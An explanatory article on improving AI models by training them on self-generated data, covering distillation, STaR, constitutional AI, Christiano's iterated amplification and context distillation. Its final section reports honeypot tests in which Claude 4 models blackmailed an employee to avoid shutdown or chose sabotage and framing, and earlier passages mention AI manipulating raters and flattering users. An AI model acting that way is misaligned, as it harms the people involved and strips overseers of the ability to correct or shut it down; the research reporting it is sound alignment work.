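# Improving an AI System by Having It Generate Its Own Training Data

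## How a dataset can be used to change an AI

Developers can use an existing AI model to write the training data for a new one. They collect many texts from the existing model, improve or select them, and train the new model on the result. If these texts are better in some respect than the existing model's default output, the new model may be better in that respect too. The best-known version is iterated distillation and amplification, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a person working with copies of the model makes the data. On a broader interpretation, a generated dataset can pass on any improvement in a model's values or skills.

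### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a token, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of the network act on one another. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, training adjusts them whenever the model makes mistakes. For text, training looks for weights θ that make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible over the dataset:

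loss(θ) = average of −log p_θ(next token | the tokens before it)

The formula contains only the text and the weights. It has no term for who wrote the text, so a page written by a model counts as much as a page written by a person.

Training runs in stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and code for every stage of training a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mixed text. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and was followed by training on long documents. Post-training then turned the model into an assistant, using example answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than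 one percent of the pretraining data. Much of post-training is finetuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Model-written text is already ordinary in post-training data, and Olmo's includes synthetic examples with long written-out reasoning.

The skills a model gains depend quite narrowly on its training data. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) trained small models on web text, mixed different specialised data into the later part of training, and then finetuned them all in the same way. In their one-billion-parameter model, a mix with 20% code cut the loss on a Python task from 2.174 to 1.888. A mathematics mix did not change that loss but improved performance on school word problems, which the code mix barely affected.

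Training data also shapes a model's tendencies. To predict human writing well, a model has to capture how people in it argue, comply or lie, as well as the facts they state. For this reason, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on a modest scale, from models of 6.9 billion parameters pretrained with varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaving AI raised them. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

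### One round of the method

Suppose a model answers hastily. A user asks it when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes two hours and 35 minutes. The model answers 11:15 because it added 40 and 35 minutes but didn't carry the extra hour. A developer then instructs the same model to draft an answer, check it and rewrite it. During the check, the model subtracts 9:40 from 11:15, gets only an hour and 35 minutes, and corrects the answer to 12:15.

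The developer runs this procedure on 100,000 questions, throws away the drafts and checks, and keeps each question with its final answer. The developer then trains a new model on these pairs. Because the right answer comes straight after the question in each pair, training makes the model more likely to write the right answer immediately.

In notation, one round looks like this:

M(t) → A(M(t)) → D(t+1) → M(t+1)

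M(t) is the teacher, the model after t rounds. A(M(t)) is the amplified system, which is the teacher plus whatever improves on its default output. Here that is the instruction to draft, check and rewrite, but elsewhere it may be more thinking time or several copies of the model. D(t+1) is the dataset that the amplified system produces, minus anything that a checker rejects. The checker may be a person, a program or another model. M(t+1) is the student, which is trained to give the amplified system's outputs directly, a step called distillation. The student can then be the teacher for the next round, perhaps on journeys with two changes.

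*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early loop of this kind for reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a set with known answers, and the program kept only the attempts that reached the correct answer. When the model got a question wrong, the program showed it the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and stored the reasoning without the hint. After 16 rounds on addition problems, the model reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without reasoning.

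The same loop can change how a model behaves. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, then had it criticise and rewrite each reply using a principle picked at random from a list of 16. They finetuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies. Crowdworkers judged the finetuned model more harmless, but less helpful, than the helpful model that had written the data. No person had labelled any of the replies as harmful. The practice has since grown, and Anthropic reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude uses the company's written account of its intended character to construct many kinds of synthetic training data.

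### What must hold for the student to improve

Let q stand for a score on whatever the developer wants to improve, such as the share of questions answered correctly. Then the gain from one round splits into two parts:

q(M(t+1)) − q(M(t)) = [q(D(t+1)) − q(M(t))] − [q(D(t+1)) − q(M(t+1))]

The first bracket is the margin by which the data are better than the teacher's default output, and the second is how much is lost in training. Suppose the hasty model answers 60% of questions correctly, the dataset is 80% correct, and the student reaches 74%. The margin is 20 points, the loss is 6, and the gain is 14. Another round can help only if the amplified student scores above 74%, and if drafting and checking still reach at most 80%, there is little left to gain.

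Without amplification or a checker, the margin is zero. This is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* can state that distillation, which needs an existing teacher, cannot directly advance the best models. That seems right for plain copying, but the method discussed here depends on the amplification or checking that comes before the copying. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) states explicitly that its version works only if several copies of the model working together, perhaps with human help, solve problems better than one copy alone. The train question easily meets a condition of this sort, since one subtraction exposes the error. It is much less clear what would expose a bad answer about how to comfort a grieving friend.

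Even a large margin is worth little if training fails to transfer it to the student, and that depends a good deal on what the developer keeps in the training record. The student in the example has to do in one step what its teacher did in three. It learns to give better answers but not to check them, because its training data contains no checks. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023) compares three kinds of record: draft, critique and revision; draft and revision; and revision alone. An advantage of the full record is that the trained model can also criticise and revise when prompted.

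Keeping the teacher's reasoning in the training data makes the student's responses longer. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), a student trained on its teacher's full reasoning reached 37.6% accuracy with responses that averaged 8,740 tokens. Students trained on a mix of full reasoning and quick answers could respond either way, but their accuracy when reasoning at length fell from 37.5% to 34.7% as the share of full reasoning in the data dropped from 60% to 20%.

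Training can also change a student in ways that nobody scored. STaR filters its training data only by whether the final answer is right, and according to *EpiCaR* (2026) this often greatly worsens calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is correct. Calibration can worsen even as q rises, because q doesn't measure it.

### Other ways to change a model

The easiest alternative for fixing the hasty model is to put "check your answer before replying" in the instructions every time someone uses it. This works immediately and needs no training, but the model uses extra tokens on every question. Because the weights don't change, the model also loses the habit when the instruction is removed. Distillation can be seen as moving the effect of such an instruction into the weights.

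Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's behaviour. The model answers, something scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The dataset method can be similar. Zelikman and colleagues show that their filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, though, the texts that change the model are generated during training, so nobody can review them beforehand. Bai and colleagues added a reinforcement learning stage after their rewriting stage. It made the model considerably more harmless, but when they trained too long, the model began to put phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of its replies to hostile prompts.

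Developers can also intervene in the model's internal workings. One technique tested in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) pushes the network's activations, its intermediate values, in a random direction whenever the text concerns a subject the model should no longer handle. To fix hasty arithmetic this way, developers would first have to find which part of the network causes the haste.

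A dataset, by contrast, is a set of files that exists before any student is trained on it. People can read it, search it, delete from it, show it to outsiders and later train a second model on it. It also allows clean comparisons. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), all the distilled students start from the same model and train in the same way, and only the generated reasoning in their data differs.

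In practice, people read samples of a generated dataset and leave the rest to programs or other models, because the full set can be too large to read. Bai and colleagues, for example, generated four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, or about 731,000 texts. At a minute each, one person would need about six years of full-time work to read them all.

### Where the student starts

Two students trained on the same dataset can still differ because they can start from different weights. A student may start from random weights, from an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved before the teacher's latest training), or from the teacher's own weights.

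Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model, and a third model that started from random weights, to match the English-only model's outputs until both behaved almost identically to it in both languages. When they later finetuned all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one relearned it quickly, while the third was about as slow as the English-only model. Matching outputs had therefore hidden the Korean in the bilingual model's weights without removing it.

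There are points in between. Lee and colleagues also damage the teacher's weights by a chosen amount before distilling:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_teacher + αβN

Here N is random noise and β sets its scale. With α at 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, and with α and β both at 1, it starts from scratch. More damage makes the unwanted capability harder to bring back but takes more computation to repair.

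Starting from scratch takes a lot of training for a general-purpose model because the student has to relearn everything, so much of the work uses one of the other two starting points. Zelikman and colleagues restart from the original pretrained model in every round to avoid overfitting, and carry over only the new dataset. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) instead merges the weights of several specialist models to give the student a strong start before it learns from those same specialists.

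Suppose the hasty model also flatters its users. A dataset of arrival times contains no flattery and nothing to correct it, so a student that continues from the teacher's weights will probably keep flattering. A student with fresh weights could get the habit from the teacher only through the data, if timetable answers can transmit it.

Disagreement about the method comes down to four questions. Can a model learn anything new from its own output, or does amplification only bring out what was already in its weights? Do faults in the data grow when each student becomes the next teacher? Can a person reading the dataset tell what the student will learn? And do values taught through data last through later training and hold in situations the data never covered?

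## Christiano's proposal: data made by a person working with copies of the model

Iterated distillation and amplification addresses a shortage of training data for the hardest tasks. A developer can train a model to play Go because a program can check who won, or to sort photographs because people can label them. Christiano and colleagues had in mind tasks like setting economic policy, advancing science or protecting a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks well enough to demonstrate them, or understand enough of the situation to judge an AI's attempt. Judging attempts by their long-run results would be far too slow. For example, someone comparing two designs for a city's transit system would wait about ten years for each new data point.

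Developers often work around this by using a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what they want. For a transit system, it might be how satisfied passengers say they are. But an AI trained hard to raise that rating could do so without improving the service. Christiano and colleagues warn that it might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into rating it highly. They consider this mismatch between proxies and what people want one of the main worries about powerful AI.

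Their alternative keeps a person as the source of the training data and gives that person a lot of help from the model being trained.

### The procedure

A person, H, gets a question Q that is too hard to answer alone, but can think of a smaller question whose answer would help. H puts that subquestion to a copy of the model, X, reads the answer, and puts another subquestion to another copy. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes an answer to Q. Each copy works independently of the others. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the combination of the person and the copies.

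To compare the transit designs, H might ask which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. H might then split the question of usefulness into which routes and groups of passengers each design serves badly, how much capacity it has, and how often it will break down. Combining the answers takes value judgements as well as facts, such as how much a shorter commute is worth compared with the disruption of building the line. X learns those judgements from the same data that teach it about capacity and cost. This is much of the proposal's appeal to Christiano and colleagues, who want X to learn the goal while it becomes competent, so that nobody has to write the goal down first and then train a capable agent to maximise it.

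It would take far too long for a person to work through every training question, so a second model, H', learns to make H's moves. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with the help of X, and the program saves each session as a transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A), where each Q_i is a subquestion and each A_i is X's answer to it.
2. H' trains on the transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
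3. H' takes H's place, works with copies of X on many more questions, and produces pairs (Q, A).
4. X trains on these pairs.

X is therefore both teacher and student, and the amplified system is Amplify^H'(X). H' needs constant updating because the copies of X return nonsense early in training and something useful later, and H responds differently to each.

In step 4, X receives only Q and A, not the subquestions, so it has to learn its own way of getting from the question to the answer. Splitting up a problem is often a slow way to solve it, and this training leaves X free to learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important for making the method widely useful. However, the subquestions no longer explain what X does, since the procedure it learns will generally differ from the one H used.

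The training questions also have to cover every subquestion that H asks, the subquestions of those, and so on down. Suppose a developer trains X only on the question of which transit design is better. X is then not trained to estimate maintenance costs, so its answers to that subquestion stay useless and H can't use them to compare the designs. In a realistic project, the developer would have to construct the full set of questions, starting from the ones people care about.

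### Following a card through 64 shuffles

One of the test tasks shows the mechanism. It uses a permutation, which is a fixed way of rearranging a set of things. For example, a machine might shuffle 64 cards the same way every time. H can look up where one shuffle sends the card at any position, and the task is to find where the card at position 5 ends up after 64 shuffles.

Write σ^k(x) for the position, after k shuffles, of the card that started at x. H splits questions using two identities:

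σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

The first covers even numbers of shuffles. The second covers odd numbers, by looking up one more shuffle at the end.

To find where the card at position 5 goes after 64 shuffles, H asks a copy of X where it goes after 32 shuffles. Suppose the answer is 41. H then asks another copy where a card at position 41 goes after 32 shuffles, and gets 18. H's answer is 18, and X trains on the pair "position 5, 64 shuffles: 18".

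H needed only two questions to produce this pair. Both copies answered immediately from their weights, because X had already trained on answers for 32 shuffles. H had built those from answers for 16, and so on down to 2. If H had worked through the whole tree of subquestions instead, it would have ended in 64 lookups.

At the start, X answers at random, so it can't help H. But H can follow a card through two or three shuffles with lookups alone, so X learns those questions first. Questions about 4 to 7 shuffles come next, since each number halves to 2 or 3, with a final lookup if it is odd. The next levels are 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and 32 to 63. The experiments stopped at 63, so the 64-shuffle question would be the first of the next level. Christiano and colleagues drew training questions equally often from each level, so X always got practice on the subquestions H would need.

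X is always a little less accurate than the amplified system, because it learns by imitating it. At each level, the amplified system is slightly less accurate than X is at the level below, because it needs several correct answers from X. If X is right 99% of the time about 32 shuffles and its mistakes are independent, two answers in a row are both right about 98% of the time. These errors could compound over many levels. As a remedy, Christiano proposes reliability amplification, which combines several copies so that together they err less often than one.

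### The 2018 results

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five tasks. Besides the shuffles, X had to work out the value of a variable in a chain of 64 definitions, add up a function over all inputs matching a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the label shared by a connected group of points. In each task X received a large body of information, such as the whole network, while H could see only small pieces of it. They chose this set-up with long documents in mind, so that a person could ask useful questions about a hundred-page design without reading all of it.

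A hand-written program played the part of H. For comparison, other models trained on the true answers in the ordinary way. The amplified version learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than the comparison models. This is a good result because X never saw a true answer to any of the harder questions. It trained on answers assembled from its own earlier answers, and H's lookups were the only source of facts. Training could easily have become unstable because the targets changed whenever X did, so the amplified system used a running average of X's recent weights instead of the latest ones.

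The method also needed much less from its expert. Ordinary training used tens of millions of labelled examples, while the amplified version called on H between 6,000 times (for the chain of definitions) and 24,000 times (for distances in a network). H' only had to learn how to split a question and combine the answers, which is much simpler than learning to answer it. If a person spent five minutes on each call, 24,000 calls would take about a year of full-time work, and ten million labels at the same pace would take more than 400 years. But producing each pair meant running H' and X between three and ten times, which roughly doubled the computation per question.

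Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it. They expect realistic tasks to need many more examples. All five test tasks have answers that a program can compute, which made the experiments easy to run and score, but the method is meant for tasks without such answers. They also suspect that many important applications would train X by reinforcement learning, with the amplified system scoring its behaviour, but they didn't try this. The results are good evidence that the loop works when somebody supplies a correct way of splitting the task, but they don't show whether anybody can supply one for economic policy.

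### Where the definition of a good answer comes from

The scheme closely resembles expert iteration, a way of training programs to play board games, and AlphaZero, which uses a similar loop to play Go, chess and shogi. A neural network proposes moves, and a search program amplifies the network by looking ahead to see where those moves lead. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The network then trains on what the search found, so the next search starts from better guesses.

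In a game, the rules determine who won, however long the search runs and however many rounds the loop goes through. Christiano and colleagues single out the lack of such an external objective as the key difference in their method. Their method defines a good answer only implicitly, through how H splits questions and combines the replies. For the shuffles this makes no difference, because H's two identities are correct. But if H is a transit planner who adds up travel times without considering who is travelling, H has in effect defined a good system as one that is fast on average. X will learn this definition, and nothing later in the training will correct it.

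The network task falls somewhere between a game and a transit plan. To find the first step of a shortest path, H gets two candidate points, one of which may be a random neighbour of the starting point. H checks that both are real neighbours and, if they are, asks copies of X which is closer to the destination. This is a small search that uses X's own estimates of distance instead of the rules of a game. It still works because the shortest distances depend on facts that H can look up, which isn't true of whether a risk is acceptable.

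To ask whether the method is sound in principle, it helps to imagine it working perfectly. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for a person answering questions with access to a model M. If M learns to imitate Amp(M) perfectly, training reaches a fixed point:

M = Amp(M)

Christiano calls this limit HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an enormous tree of people, in which each person answers a question after consulting others, who can consult others in turn. Reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so HCH is only a tool for thinking. It turns a hard question about machine learning into one about people, namely whether such a tree would give wise and competent answers.

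Hubinger argues that the tree can be trusted because it contains only humans, and the developers control what those humans do. If the people are careful and mean well, the hope is that the answers will reflect only their judgement. Memetic selection, where some messages spread because they are catchy or alarming, could prevent this. If someone far down a huge tree replies that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something, many well-meaning people may pass it up without checking it. Having good people at every position also doesn't guarantee a good result. For example, a clerk who does one step of a long calculation can't tell what the total is for, so the clerk's decency doesn't affect how anyone uses it.

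The definition also has a gap. In a comment on Christiano's post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), cousin_it noted that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. For example, if H always repeated whatever the model said, M = Amp(M) would hold for every possible model, including one that gave the same answer to every question. The equation alone therefore doesn't pick out a sensible tree. In the shuffling task, learning starts with questions that H can answer without X, which ties the answers higher in the tree to the facts. A real project would need something similar at the bottom of its tree.

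### Do important tasks split into parts?

The main objection to the scheme is that much of the thinking that matters may not break into pieces. A doctor who knows about a patient's rash, a recent trip and a new medicine may suddenly see what connects them. If three helpers each know only one of these facts, they may all report that nothing is unusual, and the doctor they report to may never think of the question that would have exposed the connection. Hubinger says that models trained this way will fall short of what people want from advanced AI if hard problems need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, but not if a person can always break a task down into easier ones. The people who make the training data can be chosen and trained to break tasks down, so the scheme doesn't require most people to be good at it.

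Christiano and colleagues reply that the scheme requires much less than efficient teamwork. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X can learn from the result, and the improved X can then take part in the next attempt. The copies don't have to work in parallel, so the scheme can also handle tasks that must be done in order. Each copy trains only to answer the question it is given, which avoids the office politics and conflicting interests that hamper human organisations. Even with those problems, human organisations often do much better than individuals.

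The best part of this reply is the low bar it sets, because the proposal can work even if teamwork is wasteful, which is easy to show. But the teamwork has to keep helping, and each round it must add more than training loses. The comparison with organisations is weaker, because colleagues in a company share years of background and can interrupt each other, while each copy of X answers one question independently and stops.

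Tests with people came soon after the proposal. In late 2018, Goldhaber and Evans had 103 volunteer programmers work on mathematical programming problems in ten-minute turns (*Solving Math Problems by Relay*). Each player was new to the problem and inherited the notes and code of earlier players. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The players started 40 problems and solved four, spending 48 hours in total. On one problem, a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 players, probably because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant recalled making the most progress when the notes set out a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the whole problem.

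These numbers look bad for the proposal, but Goldhaber and Evans caution against reading much into them. The players were new to this way of working, and 15 of the 40 problems had five players or fewer, so each of those got at most 50 minutes of work. The relay also differed from Christiano's tree because each player had to absorb everything that came before.

Ought (2020), the research organisation behind the relay, later tested a setup closer to the tree, though with people judging arguments instead of answering questions. An expert read a film review, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations as evidence against the claim. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With arguments two levels deep, the combined judgements accepted 10 of 24 true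 claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. But Ought chose the rule for combining the judgements after seeing the data, and under another reasonable rule overall accuracy dropped from 69% to 59%.

Some of the errors bear directly on the objection. One review described a woman's series of small humiliations. The passage as a whole made clear that the reviewer admired the film, but no single sentence did, so short quotations couldn't convey it. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better, but its experiment used at most two levels and couldn't show whether two were better than one.

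Early tests with language models also gave mixed results. In EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition*, the 2020 model GPT-3 worked out nested sums such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1, which are easy to split into steps. Going step by step raised its accuracy from 15% to 66% on the simplest sums, and from 1.6% to 17% on the most deeply nested ones. On multiple-choice word problems, its accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from guessing, with or without worked steps. EleutherAI suggests that the hard part was turning the words into the right calculation, a step the worked examples often left out.

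Newer models are much better at such problems, and this changes what splitting has to offer. *Select-Then-Decompose* compares several ways of answering a standard set of school word problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 33.1% | 106 |
| Reason in writing, then answer | 93.2% | 396 |
| Split into subtasks and do each separately | 92.3% | 2,443 |

Delegation beat direct answers by 59 points in *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025). This is the comparison that matters for Christiano's scheme, since X learns to answer directly. But one copy reasoning at length gets the same benefit with about a sixth of the tokens. The case for delegation therefore depends on problems too big for one copy to think through.

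There is some evidence that it can. According to Tandemly, an unsigned summary site, the model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 19% of the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 on its own and 48% as part of a system called AI Co-Mathematician. In a separate case, the system had one group of agents work on a proof and another on a counterexample. A reviewing agent found a flaw in the proof, and a mathematician then saw how to fix it. A person coordinating copies of a model is quite close to what Christiano described. However, these figures are second-hand, and they don't separate the effect of dividing the work from that of extra computation and checking.

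Other researchers have looked for ways around the objection. For tasks that don't split easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) leaves the task whole and divides the supervision among experts in different fields, whose labels rule out an answer instead of naming the right one. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the tree but makes the person's part easier. Users choose between options or rank them in a series of small decisions, and the system applies their preferences to later ones. As of October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still describes it as an open question which tasks can usefully be split and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when they are.

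Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated X could eventually choose useful subquestions itself. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, finds that plans designed by people suit tasks with well-known procedures, such as the standard stages of software development, but are too rigid to adapt to each case. It adds that language models might help with this. In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, however, H's choices define a good answer, so the more of those choices X makes, the more the data will reflect X's idea of a good answer rather than H's.

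## The wider view: any improvement can be carried by a generated dataset

Christiano's tree of people and copies, which splits questions into parts, is only one way to make a better dataset. In an online discussion of his proposal, one commenter was less interested in the gains in ability than in how developers could use the dataset to make a system more accurate, tactful, honest or willing to accept correction.

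The commenter describes a round as unpacking the model into data and then packing it up again. A model's habit of flattering people is hard to find and edit in the weights because it depends on a vast number of them. Once the model has written 100,000 replies, though, the developer can cut or rewrite the flattering sentences, and training on the edited replies puts the change back into the weights.

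Unpacking shows only the behavior that the prompts bring out. If a model flatters people who show it their business plans but not people who want help with homework, a dataset of homework questions will contain no flattery to fix. "Any improvement" is also a slight overstatement, since no dataset will make the same network run faster on the same chips. But the claim is reasonable for anything that shows in what a model writes, because training depends only on the text, though it is harder to say where the better text comes from.

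### Where repeated rounds lead

The same commenter thought of amplification as moving a model through the space of possible models, perhaps towards a few stable end states. A small calculation shows how this could work. Let x_t be the share of a model's replies that flatter the user after t rounds. Suppose that in each round a reviser repairs half of the flattering replies but spoils 2% of the honest ones by adding praise, and that the student copies the resulting dataset exactly:

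x_(t+1) = 0.5 x_t + 0.02 (1 − x_t)

A model that starts at 60% falls to 31%, then 17%, then 10%, and one that starts at 10% falls to 7%, then 5%. Both settle just below 4%, where each round spoils as many replies as it fixes.

Developers often lack data from the situations they care about, so they train the first version of a model on data from other situations. If amplification takes many different starting models to the same end state, a poor start does little lasting harm. But the reviser limits how good that end state can be. If the reviser mistakes plain speaking for rudeness and turns 20% of the honest replies into flattery, 29% of replies in the end state are flattery, and the model that started at 10% flatters more in every round.

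So the process needs a standard for what counts as better, which most tasks, unlike chess, lack. For a general AI, the commenter tentatively suggested reflection, such as thinking longer about a problem or conferring with others, as long as the model doesn't learn to satisfy a mere proxy for good thinking. The suggestion is less convincing for flattery than for train times, because a model that flatters may use the extra thinking to flatter more effectively.

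Critics of Christiano's proposal have asked why it needs repeated rounds. One very large amplification step, with enough copies working for long enough, might achieve as much without passing mistakes from one student to the next. This is consistent with the wider view, since a single round can change a trait if the data are good enough.

### Adding instructions, then deleting them

The simplest way to get better text from a model is to ask for it. In context distillation, a developer puts an instruction in front of every prompt, collects the replies, deletes the instruction and trains a student model on the remaining prompts and replies. Suppose the instruction is to name the biggest weakness of any plan before praising it. If someone describes a plan for a bakery, the model might reply that the rent would use up most of the revenue. The dataset pairs the bakery plan directly with that frank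 reply, so the student learns to be frank without being asked.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* gives a precise version of what the student learns. In that paper's notation, x is the prompt, c is the added context, y is a reply, and π stands for a model's probabilities for the next token. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) trains the student to minimise this loss:

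L(θ) = average over prompts and replies of (1/|y|) Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t) )

Here |y| is the length of the reply in tokens, and y_<t is the part before token t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are the same. At each position, the loss compares the student's probabilities for the next token without the instruction to the teacher's probabilities with it. If the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, they differ only in whether they are given the instruction, so the student only has to learn the instruction's effect.

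In the bakery example, the teacher writes the replies, so the student sees only openings that a frank model would produce. In use, the student may still begin with "What a wonderful idea", and it has had no practice in recovering from there. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of training on the teacher's text, because the student runs into partial replies that its teacher rarely produces. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the replies during training and the teacher supplies better probabilities at each token, so the training includes the student's own bad openings.

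*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to lessons that a model has drawn from records of its own earlier attempts at problems, and to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. On mathematics, text-based games and specialist tasks, students trained this way were more accurate than students trained by the other methods tested, and kept more of their ability on other kinds of task. Small students could also learn from the lessons accumulated by larger teachers.

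In on-policy training, as in reinforcement learning, nobody can remove a bad reply before the student learns from it, although people can still review the instruction and the prompts.

Context distillation can improve anything a model does better when told to, including its tone, its caution and the values it applies. The improvement comes from whoever wrote the instruction, or from the experience summarised in it, together with the model's existing ability to follow it. For example, telling a model to start with the weakest part of a business plan won't help much if it can't tell which part is weakest.

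### Rewriting against written principles

A reviser can see the whole draft, whereas an instruction at the start has to work before the model has written anything. Suppose the model's reply about the bakery praises the recipes for three paragraphs and never mentions the rent. Each sentence may be true and kind, but the reply is flawed because of what it omits. A second pass with the principle "don't leave out what the user would want to know" can catch the omission, because the reviser can compare the finished reply with the plan.

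Bai and colleagues used this operation in constitutional AI, where a model criticised and rewrote its own replies to harmful requests. People supply the principles, which can be short and general, and the model applies them to thousands of cases. A few pages of principles can therefore shape a dataset larger than a team could practically write by hand.

Rewriting suits qualities that a careful reader can judge from the text, such as honesty, tact or thoroughness. It depends on the model being better at recognising a fault than at avoiding it, which is often true of models, as it is of people, but not always. A model that doesn't know the bakery needs a licence will leave this out of the draft and won't notice the omission when it revises.

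### Keeping only what passes a check

A developer can also leave the model's outputs as they are and throw away the bad ones. STaR, the reasoning loop that Zelikman and colleagues built, works mostly in this way. Let r(x, y) be 1 if output y passes the check for question x, and 0 if it fails. The outputs that remain follow this distribution:

p_kept(y | x) = p(y | x) r(x, y) / Σ_y′ p(y′ | x) r(x, y′)

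The filter removes the failures and scales up everything else in proportion. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of solving the problem at least once, since 1 − 0.8^10 is about 0.89. When at least one attempt succeeds, a reliable checker ensures that the dataset contains only correct solutions to the problem, even though the model usually fails to solve it.

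The improvement comes from the checker, which might be an answer key or a program that runs code against tests. The method can improve any property that the checker measures, but tends not to improve others. Filtering also favours what the model already does fairly well. Without a limit on how many solutions to keep per problem, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time, and a problem it never solves supplies none.

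ReST-EM, from Google DeepMind, is an early multi-round version of this method. Clark explains in *Import AI 353* that the model generates many solutions to each problem, and a program scores each one as right or wrong. In each round, the researchers finetune the original pretrained model on the correct solutions, as Zelikman and colleagues did. Performance on competition mathematics improved over several rounds. On programming problems it improved at first and then got worse, which the researchers suspected was due to overfitting. The programming set was probably also too small for the model to improve as much as it did on mathematics.

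The model trained on mathematics also did significantly better than the original on a range of other reasoning tasks when it wrote out its reasoning. This suggests that it learned more than how to solve one type of problem. But for each new task, the method still needs a fair number of problems from people and a way to score the answers. Both are easy to find for programming or mathematics. There is no answer key for how an assistant should treat someone who asks for help hiding a mistake from their employer, so developers usually have another model judge such replies.

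### Voting over several attempts

Where no checker exists, agreement among a model's own attempts can serve as a rough substitute. The developer has the model answer each question many times, keeps the most common answer, and trains the student to give that answer in a single attempt. If the model is right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority of 11 attempts is right about 75% of the time, so the student can learn from answers that are better than the model's single attempts.

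Voting helps when the wrong attempts give many different answers, because the right answer can then win even if it appears in only 40% of attempts. But if the wrong attempts all give the same answer and the model is right 40% of the time, the right answer wins the vote on only about 25% of questions. The hasty model that forgets to carry the hour gives 11:15 again and again, so voting would select the wrong answer.

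Voting can therefore improve accuracy and consistency on questions whose answers a program can compare. It is much less useful for open-ended writing. Eleven letters of condolence will all differ, and their most common phrases are unlikely to be the best. A developer could have the model vote on which letter is kindest, but the votes would reflect the model's idea of kindness.

### Training data that resembled the test

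Anthropic applied several of these operations to the same problem in its work on blackmail. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions. In one test, an AI working in an office learns from company emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless the employee called off the shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) used this test and two others, in which the AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Such tests are called honeypots because they tempt the model to do something wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time on average.

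The team first made training data that closely resembled the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. A judge model kept only the transcripts in which the assistant declined. Training on about 10,000 of these, or 30 million tokens, only lowered the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%.

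This effect is surprisingly small, given that every transcript showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. Filtering with a preference model, which Anthropic uses to rate replies during reinforcement learning, worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging what counted as good behaviour in these situations.

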